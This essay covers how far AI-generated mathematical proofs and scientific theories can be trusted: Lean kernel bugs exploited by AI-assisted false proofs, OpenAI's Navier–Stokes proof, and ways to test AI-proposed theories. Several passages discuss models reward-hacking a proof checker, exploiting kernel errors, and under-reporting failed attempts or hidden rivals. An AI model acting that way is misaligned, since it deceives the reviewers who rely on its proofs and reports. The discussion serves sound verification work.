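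The same problem arises in proofs about software. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a file-compression program, and proved that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. That theorem alone would also hold for a program that did not compress anything. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes how a Claude agent attacked lean-zip with more than 105 million test runs and found no memory faults in the verified code. The agent did find a way to crash the unverified part that reads archive headers, and a memory fault in Lean's runtime, which every compiled Lean program needs to run. A proof that an AI system is safe would also depend on something it did not verify, namely a model of the world.

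### Errors in the checkers

A kernel is unsound if it can accept a proof of a contradiction. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so one such error is enough to prove anything. Other proof assistants besides Lean have had these errors. In 2026 people using Claude Opus 4.6 found seven in Rocq, and Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that Isabelle has had some too.

On 22 July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a bug, one of several that summer, that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026), an attacker could exploit it only by running hostile code in the same process as the kernel, so it did not affect people who used Comparator.

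Three days later Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture, which nobody has proved, says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The disproof contained no "sorry", and both Lean and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it.

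skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the developers' account of what had gone wrong. When the kernel processed one kind of nested definition, it dropped some of the inputs before it had checked them, so a badly formed input could get through. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of "False", Lean's name for a statement that can never be true. This showed that the fault lay in the kernel and had nothing to do with the Collatz conjecture. The developers had a fix ready an hour after his report and released it that day as Lean 4.32.2.

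According to the developers, the two kernels failed because of different errors, not the shared blind spots that DeMillo and Lipton blame. Nanoda did check the input that Lean's kernel ignored, but it had a separate error, which Jeremy Chen had reported and its maintainers had fixed a week before. In the place that Lean's kernel didn't check, Kumar's proof had something that the old nanoda would also accept. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. The shared-blind-spot explanation does fit lean4lean, which had the same error as the official kernel because its author had carried over that part of the official design.

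The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) concludes that one proof can exploit unrelated errors in two checkers. Suppose each checker wrongly accepts one flawed proof in 1,000, and their errors are unrelated. About one in a million accidentally flawed proofs would then get past both. Those odds don't apply to someone searching for a false proof that both will accept, who needs one error in each checker and a way to combine them. A second checker still makes that harder, but much less so than the one-in-a-million figure suggests.

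More errors came to light in August. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) lists five confirmed errors, including the two from July. Only two of the five, the Collatz error and one other, could make Comparator accept a false proof when it ran only the official kernel. On 21 August the developers fixed more errors, some with help from Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who used the company's internal models. An OpenAI agent had used one of these errors to produce two false proofs, both of which nanoda rejected. But nanoda accepted a false proof based on another error, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* (2026). The developers believed that lean4lean did not have that error.

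A false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem followed on 9 September. Lean can accept the result of a long calculation from compiled code without checking it. Using GPT-5.6, the security company Trail of Bits found that the compiled version of one text-handling function disagreed with its logical definition on an extreme input. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* shows how this disagreement produced a contradiction, and from it a theorem that Lean marked as proved. The kernel worked correctly. A fourth entry in the list of axioms showed that the proof relied on compiled code, but a reviewer who checked only that Lean had marked the theorem as proved would have missed this.

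### What a reviewer should ask for

The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* gives basic guidelines for people who claim to have proved something in Lean. These guidelines and the failures of 2026 suggest five questions to ask about a formal proof.

1. What is the exact statement? It is best to use a version that somebody other than the author wrote before the proof existed.
2. Which definitions does the statement use that are not in Mathlib? A person should read all of them and try them on cases with known answers.
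3. Which axioms does the proof use? Anything beyond the three standard ones is either an assumption to add to the conclusion or a sign that the proof relies on compiled code.
4. Does anything behind the theorem contain a "sorry"? The axiom list will show it, but the reviewer should also confirm that the build includes the file with the main theorem. A project can compile without errors if Lean never opens that file.
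5. Which checkers accepted the proof, and in which versions? Lean's acceptance of an untrusted proof on 27 July 2026 means little until somebody runs the proof again with the repaired kernel.

Most of these questions don't need a specialist in the proof's subject. Checking the statement and the definitions does, and may take an expert a day or more if the field is unfamiliar, but that is still much less time than reading the proof would take.

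The last three questions should become easier to answer. Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, plans to offer a single command by February 2027 that re-checks a proof with every kernel shipped with Lean. It is also expanding Palomar, a public registry that records the exact statement of a verified result, the libraries it depends on and reviewers' comments. Such a registry could also help readers assess the statement, because they could see what earlier readers had questioned.

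### Whether checking only moves the trust

DeMillo and Lipton argue that formal checking hides the need for trust without removing it. To accept one of OpenAI's checked manuscripts, they write, a mathematician has to trust the language model's reasoning, the translation into Lean, the version of Lean and the engineers who wrote the kernel. The kernel in turn depends on a compiler and an operating system. They cite Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture on how a compromised compiler can plant a flaw in a program whose source code looks clean. They also warn about the concentration of risk in shared libraries, where a false result could be used to prove anything built on top of it.

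The language model does not belong on DeMillo and Lipton's list. If the kernel works, a proof it accepts is valid wherever it came from, and the translation into Lean matters only for the statement and its definitions. DeMillo and Lipton also point out that OpenAI withdrew and revised several of its October manuscripts because of errors. They don't say whether any of these had a Lean check, and most of the 722 did not, so the errors are hard to count against formal checking.

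They are right about the rest of the list. Trust does move, but it matters where. Without machine checking, a reader of the Riemann proof would have to trust 17 million lines that almost nobody has read. Machine checking moves most of that trust to a few far shorter kernels. Everyone who uses Lean depends on those kernels, and many people have an interest in breaking them. The Lean Kernel Arena tests them more thoroughly than anyone could test an individual mathematician's judgement, using both valid and invalid proofs, and ranks them first by how many invalid proofs they wrongly accept.

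Programmers can also prove that a kernel is correct. Mint reports that two of the kernels that accepted the Riemann proof, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. DeMillo and Lipton could fairly reply that something has to check those proofs too, and that they depend on a formal description of Lean's rules. Kurt Gödel also proved that a consistent system as powerful as Lean's cannot prove its own consistency, so some assumption about the logic always remains. Still, specialists can study the description of the rules for years, and it doesn't grow with each new theorem.

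Exported proofs address part of the worry about concentration. The communities that certified the Riemann proof checked an inert export, a file that contains the definitions and proof terms but cannot run any code. Anyone can inspect such a file, or write a new kernel years later and use it to check the old proof. If a kernel error let a false result into a library, rechecking the library with the repaired kernel would expose it. The damage could still be serious if people had already acted on the result. For example, a company that released a program because of a false proof of its security might not be able to undo the consequences.

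Thompson's attack is harder to rule out completely. Nanoda is written in Rust and the official kernel in C++, so a compromised compiler for one would not automatically affect the other. An attacker could in principle compromise both compilers, or the hardware. This seems a remote worry for a theorem in number theory, since an attacker would gain little. It is more reasonable when a proof protects money or controls access to a dangerous system.

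Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* goes further than most defenders of formal checking by claiming that the Riemann proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs at once. This ignores possible errors in the statement, the definitions and the logic that all the programs share. The omission hardly matters for the Riemann Hypothesis, because the statement was already in Mathlib and many people have used the logic. It would matter a great deal for a new theorem about objects that an AI system had defined for the purpose.

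The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof of the hypothesis, still listed it as unsolved on 22 November. The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to unwire.hk. These requirements are close to the social process that DeMillo and Lipton defend, and they give people time to understand the proof and find errors in the kernels.

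### A bet on the next false proof

In September 2026 two specialists in formal methods, Max and Thomas, bet 256 dollars on whether a flawed AI proof would fool experts. Max wins if, within a year, somebody posts a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers examine and discuss it, and the flaw takes at least 48 hours to come to light. The flaw could be that the statement is subtly wrong or that the proof exploits an error in Lean.

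Both expect people to find more errors in Lean and AI systems to exploit them. Max expects the exploitation mainly because of how companies train these systems. Lean clearly accepts or rejects every proof, which makes it an attractive source of training rewards. But a system rewarded whenever Lean accepts its proof is also rewarded when that proof is false, and Max thinks this kind of training consistently produces systems that cheat. He also points out that it is unclear whether OpenAI's models found all their kernel errors because somebody asked them to look, or found some while trying to earn rewards. If they found any while trying to earn rewards, this training is already teaching them to deceive a checker.

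Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean code at the Mathlib Initiative, doubts that a false proof would stay hidden for long once experts became suspicious. An exploit has to do something unusual, and experts have many ways to look for it in Lean. For example, if someone writes the faulty definition from the Collatz disproof back out as ordinary Lean code, Lean rejects it before it reaches the kernel. Experts could run that test automatically on every definition in a proof. Thomas also thinks Lean has a limited number of places where an exploit could hide, however capable AI systems become.

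His argument is strongest for short proofs. He admits that it doesn't apply in the same way to a small exploit hidden in a huge proof, and that he has given less thought to wrong statements. The Riemann proof is as large as the proofs he worries about, although it avoids the problem of wrong statements better than most. Its reviewers also had verified kernels, which the Collatz disproof never had to get past. A false proof would now have to pass more checks than Kumar's did in July, if reviewers use all of them.

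The bet runs until September 2027, and no known case has settled it yet. Its outcome will be slightly biased evidence, because Max can win only if somebody finds the flaw. If a false proof went undetected for the whole year, Thomas would win.

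## Reading a proof that experts cannot yet follow

Mathematicians can have good reason to believe a theorem before any of them can explain why it is true. OpenAI put them in this position in September 2026 with a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Two weeks later, few mathematicians thought the proof was wrong, but several said they had learned almost nothing from it.

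### What OpenAI claimed

The equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. If u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f any outside force, then

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p = νΔu + f,

and the fluid cannot be compressed. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a proof of any one of four statements. In statements A and B, a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth. In C and D, some flow breaks down under a smooth outside force. The members of each pair differ only in whether the fluid fills all of space or repeats periodically.

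OpenAI claimed C and D. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026), one of the first papers to study the construction, states the exact theorem. For every viscosity, there is a smooth force, acting in a bounded region for a limited time, that sets a resting fluid in motion and drives its speed towards infinity as time approaches 1, while its energy stays finite. This leaves A and B open, so a fluid with no external force may still stay smooth forever. Someone who has only heard that AI "solved Navier–Stokes" could easily think OpenAI claimed a different theorem.

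The theorem is hard to prove mainly because the force must be smooth. Anyone can choose a velocity that becomes infinite at time 1, put it into the equation and define the force as whatever is left over, but normally that force becomes infinite too. OpenAI needed a flow whose enormous terms cancel precisely enough to keep the force smooth.

### How OpenAI made the proof

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the work, which began on 1 September after the company heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Clay problems. Some groups of AI agents received statements A and B, and others received C and D. Nearly 100 agents first settled an easier question in about 50 hours, by showing that the Euler equations (Navier–Stokes without viscosity) can blow up with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems, gave them the Euler result,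 and used its coding tool Codex to pass the most useful ideas between groups.

The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once. They finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, then took 17 hours to write and verify a Lean version. On 8 September OpenAI released the Lean proof with a 166-page manuscript. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) puts the Lean version at 616,000 lines.

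The general approach came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, mathematicians who had spent years building similar flows by hand. Howlett (2026) reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on related problems with Levent Alpöge, alleges that OpenAI had learned of their method, and that OpenAI denies this.

OpenAI had asked for both answers, and an AI system can write a plausible argument for a false one. The 166-page manuscript in favour of blowup would therefore have been weak evidence by itself, however impressive it looked. The Lean proof is much stronger evidence because, barring a kernel error, Lean would have rejected an invalid argument for either answer.

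### From a checked proof to a readable one

In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (22 September 2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that the Lean code had compiled as expected and that mathematicians seemed to agree the proof was correct. The proof had also passed the community's own checkers.

Gómez-Serrano complained that the manuscript did not explain which parts were important and which were routine, and Buckmaster called it "a terribly written paper". James Maynard of Oxford, a Fields medallist, found it very hard to get any understanding from it. Gamburd, writing soon after the announcement, knew of nobody who had publicly claimed to have read it in full.

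Lei and Ren, two mathematicians at Fudan University, then rewrote it. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) covered the first half in September, and *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026) covered the rest in November. Their readable version is more than 280 pages long, which is longer than the original.

In their account, the construction starts with a whirl of fluid that keeps roughly the same shape as it shrinks and speeds up. Near the end, the speed rises at least about tenfold each time the time remaining falls a hundredfold. When Lei and Ren put this whirl into the equation, the leftover force becomes infinite, but only in a ring-shaped region around the axis.

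Lei and Ren cancel that leftover with rapid ripples. A ripple such as cos x averages to zero, but its square averages to one half, so ripples can carry momentum from one place to another without changing the average velocity. Each ripple grows by drawing on the shear in the whirl, and then viscosity damps it. They choose ripples that carry just enough momentum to cancel the infinite part of the force. This creates smaller errors, which an endless series of further corrections removes. All the corrections stay inside the ring, so the fluid outside it still blows up.

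Experts therefore now have a human account of the whole argument as well as a machine check. The human account did not exist in September, and it makes the proof considerably easier to trust, since Lei and Ren would probably have noticed if the manuscript and the theorem did not match. But formal recognition will take longer. Gamburd reports that within a week of the announcement the Clay Institute had used the cautious phrase "apparently been settled". Its prize rules require a two-year wait, so it could not have considered an award before September 2028, even if a journal had published the proof at once. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, has said of the Riemann proof that the rules come from "a pre-AI era".

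### The October manuscripts

OpenAI followed the Navier–Stokes proof with 722 manuscripts on 6 October, 162 of which came with a Lean check. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (Hadari and Koberda, 2026) describes reactions ranging from enthusiasm to revulsion. Mathematicians organised seminars on individual results and began writing their own expositions, but OpenAI had produced the manuscripts much faster than people could read them.

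A reader can treat the 162 results as theorems once somebody has read the formal statements and definitions and the proofs have passed the stricter checks. Lean checked only the formal proof, so the manuscript could still contain a wrong step or describe a stronger result than the one Lean checked. The formal theorem is therefore safer to rely on than the abstract.

The other 560 manuscripts are leads, and someone who needs one of them should first find a specialist to read it or get it formalised. If neither is possible, they can make their own result conditional on the manuscript, though it has been tested far less than the Riemann Hypothesis had been. A manuscript that gives an explicit counterexample may be an exception, since the reader can often test the counterexample directly, however the AI system found it.

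The 560 manuscripts without a Lean check may be less reliable than the 162 with one. If OpenAI tried to formalise more of them and some attempts failed because the proofs were wrong, the unchecked manuscripts would have a higher error rate than the collection as a whole.

The reader should also record which version they used, because OpenAI has already withdrawn and revised several manuscripts. *Finite-time blowup of the Euler equation without forcing* (2026) is a good example. It cites OpenAI's earlier Euler manuscript section by section and identifies the file by its SHA-256 hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file.

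### A hundred papers, one of them wrong

A low error rate doesn't solve this problem. In *The Shape of Math To Come*, Kontorovich (2025) imagines an AI system that writes 100 mathematics papers a day, of which 99 are completely right, but the reader doesn't know which one is wrong. He says he would not rely on such a system.

A reader could still look through all 100 papers for ideas and conjectures, because a flawed paper can suggest a good question. They could also use a single result and accept a 1 per cent risk, which is reasonable if a mistake would waste only a week's work.

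They could not safely build on many of the papers at once. If they use ten of them, chosen at random, in a new proof, there is a 10 per cent chance that the flawed one is among them. If they use fifty, the chance is 50 per cent. Others who build on the new proof inherit that risk and add their own.

Checking everything is hardly practical. If each paper takes a week to read carefully, reading one day's output would take nearly two years. If careful readers catch four errors out of five, a paper that passes a reading still has about a 0.2 per cent chance of being wrong. That is an improvement, but only for the papers somebody has read.

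Mathematicians use the quality of the writing and the handling of difficult cases to decide which human-written papers to read more suspiciously. Kontorovich points out that these signals don't help when 100 equally polished papers come from a single source. He would rather have ten papers a year with formal proofs, provided he could read the formal statements himself.

He concludes that any error rate above zero makes such a tool unusable. This is too strong, since mathematicians already use a literature that contains mistakes and that, he concedes, may be less than 99 per cent reliable. But he is right that knowing the error rate does not show which results are wrong. If OpenAI's 560 unformalised manuscripts were as reliable as his imaginary system, five or six of them would be wrong.

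Readers also have less need than before to choose between many unchecked papers and a few checked ones. When Kontorovich wrote, he could not state in Lean most of the theorems that interested him. A year later, GPT-6 Astra formalised the Navier–Stokes proof in 17 hours. A reader who wants one paper out of the hundred may now be able to have only that one formalised.

### What understanding adds to correctness

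Even when a theorem is certainly true, an explanation can add more than satisfaction. People who understand a proof can do at least three things with it that a certificate does not allow.

Experts who cannot follow a proof can still notice that it proves the wrong statement. Kontorovich reproduces an imaginary conversation that the mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote in 2000. A mathematician asks a computer whether every large enough set of whole numbers with a certain density contains three numbers of the form a, a + d and a + 2d. The computer answers yes, and suggests d = 0. The answer is correct but useless, because the mathematician forgot to rule out zero. Lean would accept the computer's proof. Someone who knew why the real theorem is difficult would see at once that anything provable in one line must be a different statement.

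Mathematicians can also reuse the method. Lei and Ren wrote their second paper so that it relies on the first only for six listed properties of the whirl. Anyone who can construct a different flow with those properties can apply the second paper to it without reading the first. The Lean version also contains every step, but a mathematician would struggle to find where the two parts of the proof separate in its 616,000 lines of code.

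Third, they can find out which assumptions matter. Lei and Ren's first paper gives an exact formula for one feature of the whirl, but in the second they observe that they need only know that this feature is smooth and stays above some positive number. It is essential, however, that the whirl leave behind a force that the ripples can cancel. Ripples of this kind can push only in certain directions, because doubling a ripple's size quadruples the momentum it carries and reversing its sign leaves that momentum unchanged. Much of the first paper is about making sure the whirl leaves a suitable force.

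*Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol, 2026) proves that certain flows which become symmetrical around an axis cannot blow up if the outside force is analytic. This condition is stricter than smoothness, because the values of an analytic function in a tiny region determine it everywhere. An appendix uses OpenAI's manuscript to show that the flow described there has the symmetry the theorem requires. The blowup therefore seems to depend on a force that is smooth but not analytic, which is relevant to whether it could happen in a real fluid.

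Their appendix is also a good example of how to use an unchecked proof. They state that they did not verify OpenAI's construction, and they confine everything that depends on it to the appendix, so their main theorem would still hold even if the construction turned out to be wrong.

Machines are better than people at identifying the axioms a proof uses. Gamburd recalls that Henri Poincaré, in 1902, valued the idea of a reasoning machine because, without intuition, it could reveal axioms that people use without noticing. Lean does this when it lists a proof's axioms, but it does not determine whether a weaker assumption would have been enough, which is a new mathematical problem each time.

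### Three earlier disputes

For fifty years, mathematicians have argued about proofs they could not fully check. The first famous case was the four-colour theorem, the theorem that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to 1,936 configurations and checked them by computer (Yu and Jia, 2025, *Truth Without Comprehension*).

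The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting this result meant changing what counts as a proof. Mathematicians had expected that a person could read through all of a proof, and nobody had done so here. They were relying partly on an experiment, which depended on a computer having run correctly. Haken was less troubled. Gamburd quotes him as saying that the computer could have printed the whole proof, perhaps on 30,000 pages, "but who wanted to see it?"

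Tymoczko was right that part of the evidence for the four color theorem was experimental, although mathematicians had long relied on calculations and published theorems they had not checked themselves. The doubt was also fairly narrow, because Appel and Haken understood their strategy and could explain it, and people had to take only a large number of routine cases on trust. Georges Gonthier removed most of that doubt in 2005 by completing a formal proof in Rocq, then called Coq.

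Thomas Hales ran into similar trouble with the Kepler conjecture. In 1998 he announced a proof that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. After years of work, a team of referees reported that they were 99 per cent certain the proof was correct, but could not check all the computer calculations. Their figure was a judgement about one proof, whereas Kontorovich's is a frequency. Hales responded by leading Flyspeck, a project to formalise the proof, which finished in 2014. Yu and Jia report that an argument of a few hundred printed pages became about half a million lines of code.

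Formalisation worked in both cases because people already agreed on what the argument was. Mathematicians had no such agreement about Shinichi Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture, which concerns the prime factors of numbers that satisfy a + b = c. He posted the proof in 2012, in more than 500 pages of largely new concepts. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week discussing it with him in Kyoto and concluded that one essential step had no proof. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood his theory. A journal he edited published the work in 2021, with other editors handling the review, but many specialists still did not accept it.

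In September 2026 experts agreed that OpenAI's theorem was true, but they could not explain it. Mochizuki and some colleagues, by contrast, said they understood his argument, but they could not convince other experts that it proved his theorem. Understanding is therefore good evidence of correctness only when other people can come to share it and reach the same verdict. A complete formal proof of Mochizuki's theorem would show that it was true, but not necessarily that his original argument had contained the disputed step.

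### Whether acceptance should wait for an explanation

Yu and Jia describe two camps. A traditionalist holds that an argument nobody can understand is not a proof. An accelerationist is happy for machines to lead, and expects new ideas to emerge from a large enough store of verified theorems. The accelerationist cites calculus, which people used for over a century before anyone made it rigorous. The comparison doesn't fit very well, because the first readers of OpenAI's proof had the rigour that early calculus lacked but not the intuition that its users relied on.

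Yu and Jia propose a compromise in which every proof must have at least one shortened version that a given checker, human or machine, can handle with its resources. They admit that nobody has a standard way to measure how much meaning a summary loses, and that some proofs may have no adequate summary.

Gamburd argues forcefully for the traditionalist side. For three centuries, with a few disputed exceptions, mathematicians certified only what some mathematician understood. He compares having a formal certificate to knowing that a route is not blocked without knowing why it goes where it does. Koberda (2026), in *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, adds the practical argument that a society needs experts who can question and overrule a machine's judgement, and that people do not become experts by collecting correct answers.

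Koberda's argument is a good reason to pay for explanations, but not a reason to doubt a verified theorem until the explanation arrives. Hadari and Koberda are more exact about the position after the Riemann proof. They write that mathematicians could publicly justify their belief in the theorem the day after the proof's release, but could not yet say why the argument worked or which of its ideas mattered. At that point, someone who only needs the theorem to be true can use it, provided that people have read its statement carefully, but a university that wants to teach the proof has to wait for the explanation.

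There is a better case for delaying some rewards. Gamburd observes that AI companies can train their systems on the proof checker's verdict, which is the same for a clear proof and an impenetrable one. If prizes and prestige also depend only on that verdict, companies will have little reason to make their proofs readable. OpenAI has since set up an independent group of mathematicians to help review and share its results, but the Navier–Stokes proof became readable mainly because Lei and Ren spent the autumn rewriting it. They claim no original mathematical contribution for that work, and mathematicians who want the 722 manuscripts rewritten too will have to find a way to credit the people who do it.

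## Weighing a theory before its basic assumptions can be tested

Lean can check the mathematics in a scientific theory, but only experiments can show whether the theory's assumptions are true. Sometimes the decisive experiment is decades away, so scientists have to rely on indirect evidence. They ask whether the theory has predicted anything new, whether it agrees with established results, whether it explains several things at once, and whether anyone has found a workable alternative.

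All of this evidence is weaker when the theory comes from an AI system. The system has usually read about the results it explains, and it can write thousands of theories and present only the best.

### What physicists had in favour of the aether

The aether once had all four kinds of support. In 1818 Augustin Fresnel, who thought of light as a wave in the aether, published a formula for how much a moving transparent material drags light along with it. For water, the formula predicts a drag of about 43 per cent of the water's speed. In 1851 Hippolyte Fizeau sent light through flowing water and measured roughly that amount. Fresnel's waves also behave like straight rays when the objects they meet are much larger than a wavelength, so he could keep what the older ray optics had got right.

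James Clerk Maxwell then linked light to electricity and magnetism. In 1862 he calculated from electrical measurements that waves in an electromagnetic medium would travel at 310,740 kilometres a second. Fizeau's figure for the speed of light was 314,858, only 1.3 per cent higher, and Maxwell concluded that light was a wave in the same medium. Hardly any physicist at the time could picture a wave without a material medium, and in 1878 Maxwell wrote in the Encyclopaedia Britannica that there could be no doubt that a material substance filled the space between the planets.

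Special relativity kept Maxwell's equations and dropped the aether. It also accounts for Fizeau's 1851 result, through its rule for adding velocities. Physicists had good evidence for the equations, but they had also counted it as evidence for the aether, which the equations did not need. A reviewer can sometimes catch this mistake by asking whether each success would still follow if the doubtful assumption were false. The question would probably not have helped in 1851, because nobody knew how to derive Fresnel's formula without an aether.

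### Predictions and the number of attempts

A correct prediction is good evidence when the author could not have fitted the theory to the answer, even if the answer was already known. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for a small shift in Mercury's orbit that had puzzled astronomers for more than fifty years. This was strong evidence because the theory contained no number he could have adjusted to match the shift.

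Fitting is much harder to rule out when an AI system produced the theory. Its training data may include the experimental result and many attempts to explain it, so the system can work backwards from the answer and then present it as a consequence of the theory. People do this too. In 1929, Arthur Eddington argued that the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, had to be exactly 1/136. When measurements pointed to about 1/137, he revised his argument to add one to the denominator.

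Selection can produce the same false impression without any fitting. Suppose a system writes 1,000 worthless theories, and each guesses the results of ten yes-or-no experiments. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so there is about a 62 per cent chance that at least one will, and a reader who sees only that theory will be impressed.

The usual remedy is to register predictions before the data exist. Suppose a hypothetical AI system, Heron, has a theory that a model's goals settle early in training. Before anyone trains the next ten models, Heron could predict when each one's goals will settle and give the list to an outsider. Those results can't have been in Heron's training data. But correct predictions are weak evidence unless the outsider publishes everything Heron submitted, because a system could register all 1,024 possible sets of answers to ten yes-or-no questions,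 and one of them would be right.

If the data already exist, someone can withhold part of them from the system. The withheld data should never have appeared online, and they become a weaker test each time they are reused. If a system tries 1,000 theories on the same hidden data and keeps the one with the best score, that score again reflects selection. The lucky theory above would have to pass ten new experiments, and its chance of doing so by luck is only 1 in 1,024.

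The reviewer also needs to know how many theories the system tried. Multiplying that number by the chance that a single worthless theory would do as well gives a rough correction. If a worthless theory has an even chance of passing each experiment, the result for 1,000 theories and ten experiments is close to 1, so a perfect score is weak evidence. With twenty experiments the result falls to about 1 in 1,000, which makes a perfect score much stronger evidence. The count should come from the computer's logs and include abandoned drafts, because the system's own report may leave them out.

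Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* gives success rates that include the failed designs. Claude models designed proteins to bind to 15 chosen targets. More than 20 per cent of the designs worked, with rates for individual targets ranging from 0 to 90 per cent. Adaptyv, which tested the designs in its laboratory, says it is releasing the sequences and experimental data. Adaptyv has an interest in the results because it sells this kind of testing and worked with Anthropic on the project, but outsiders can repeat the tests.

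### Agreement with old results, and unification

A new theory should reproduce established results wherever experiments have confirmed them. At 1 per cent of the speed of light, for example, relativity's formula for kinetic energy differs from Newton's by less than 0.01 per cent. A theory that fails such a test is wrong, or at least needs repair. But passing does little to help a reviewer choose among the surviving theories, because they all pass.

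An AI system can easily construct a theory that agrees with all existing measurements. It can take the accepted theory and add a term too small to show up in any experiment so far, and it could produce thousands of theories this way. Agreement is better evidence when the author didn't aim for it. To test for that kind of agreement, a reviewer can ask specialists to work out what the established theory implies in an unusual case that no textbook covers. The specialists keep their answer private until the new theory's answer has been derived.

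Unification is stronger evidence, if it is real. In Maxwell's theory, measurements of electricity fixed the speed of light, so Maxwell had nothing to adjust. An AI system could easily write a "unified" theory that uses the same words for two subjects but has separate adjustable numbers for each. A reviewer should ask whether a measurement in one subject determines anything in the other.

Even that can happen by chance if the system has tried enough formulas. Suppose a wrong formula's answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in a tenfold range, measured on a logarithmic scale. About one wrong formula in ninety would come as close to the speed of light as Maxwell's did. A system that tried 1,000 wrong formulas would find about eleven such matches, and any of them could make a persuasive paper.

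### The no-alternatives argument

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, prove that a failed search for rival theories can be evidence for the theory scientists already have. If scientists search hard for a rival and find none, there are probably few rivals to find. If there are few, the existing theory is more likely to agree with all past and future observations.

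A rival theory has to meet the same theoretical requirements, fit the existing data and make different predictions about future experiments. Two theories that differ only in the value of some parameter count as one. An AI system that reports 10,000 failed alternatives may therefore have tried only three ideas, with thousands of settings each.

The proof needs five conditions.

1. For someone who already knows how many rivals exist, the failed search is no further evidence about the theory. An AI system could break this condition by withholding rivals when it has signs that the theory is wrong.
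2. The number of rivals is independent of how difficult the search is, where difficulty includes the searchers' skill and resources. This is doubtful if hard problems tend to allow more solutions. Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, proves a more general theorem that addresses this assumption.
3. Extra rivals never make a failed search more likely, and extra difficulty never makes it less likely.
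4. Extra rivals never make it more likely that the existing theory is right.
5. At least two different numbers of rivals are possible, and with the smaller number both a failed search and a correct theory are strictly more likely.

Let T mean that the theory is right and F that the search failed. Write yₖ for the probability that there are k rivals, tₖ for the probability of T if there are k, and fₖ for the probability of F if there are k, averaged over the possible levels of difficulty. F supports T if the two occur together more often than they would by chance, that is, if P(T and F) is greater than P(T) × P(F). The first two conditions give

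P(T and F) = Σ yₖtₖfₖ, P(T) = Σ yₖtₖ, P(F) = Σ yₖfₖ.

Multiplying out and grouping the terms in pairs gives

P(T and F) − P(T)P(F) = Σ yᵢyₖ(tᵢ − tₖ)(fᵢ − fₖ), summed over all pairs with i < k.

The third and fourth conditions ensure that neither bracket is ever negative, and the fifth ensures that at least one term is positive. The sum is therefore positive, so F supports T. Dividing the sum by P(F) gives how much belief in T should rise.

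For example, suppose a theory is equally likely to have no rivals or nine. With no rivals it is certainly right, and with nine it has a 1 in 10 chance, so belief in it starts at 0.55, the average of 1 and 0.1. If there are no rivals, a search is bound to find none. If there are nine, suppose the search has a 20 per cent chance of missing them all. The sum has a single term, 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.18, and P(F) is 0.6, so finding no rivals raises belief by 0.30 to 0.85.

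If the searchers share a blind spot and would miss all nine rivals 80 per cent of the time, the term falls to 0.045, P(F) rises to 0.9, and belief reaches only 0.60. If they were certain to miss all nine, a failed search would leave belief at 0.55.

Repeating a poor search helps only if the repetitions fail independently. Ten independent searches that each miss 80 per cent of the time would all fail only about 11 per cent of the time, and belief in the theory would reach 0.91, but ten copies of one AI system that always miss the same theories leave it at 0.60. The calculation therefore depends heavily on the miss rate, which a reviewer can try to measure, for example by training a model only on physics written before 1905 and seeing how often it proposes something like special relativity. A good result would be encouraging, though the next missing idea might be harder to find.

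### How much a failed search can show

The theorem holds even if there might be infinitely many rivals, as long as nobody is certain that there are. But it guarantees only that belief in the theory rises, possibly by very little. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that a failed search is also evidence that the problem is too hard for the people working on it, and that it may support this explanation more than it supports the theory. In the example, if the reviewer starts with a 0.5 probability that the searchers have the blind spot, the failed search raises that probability to 0.6 and belief in the theory to 0.70.

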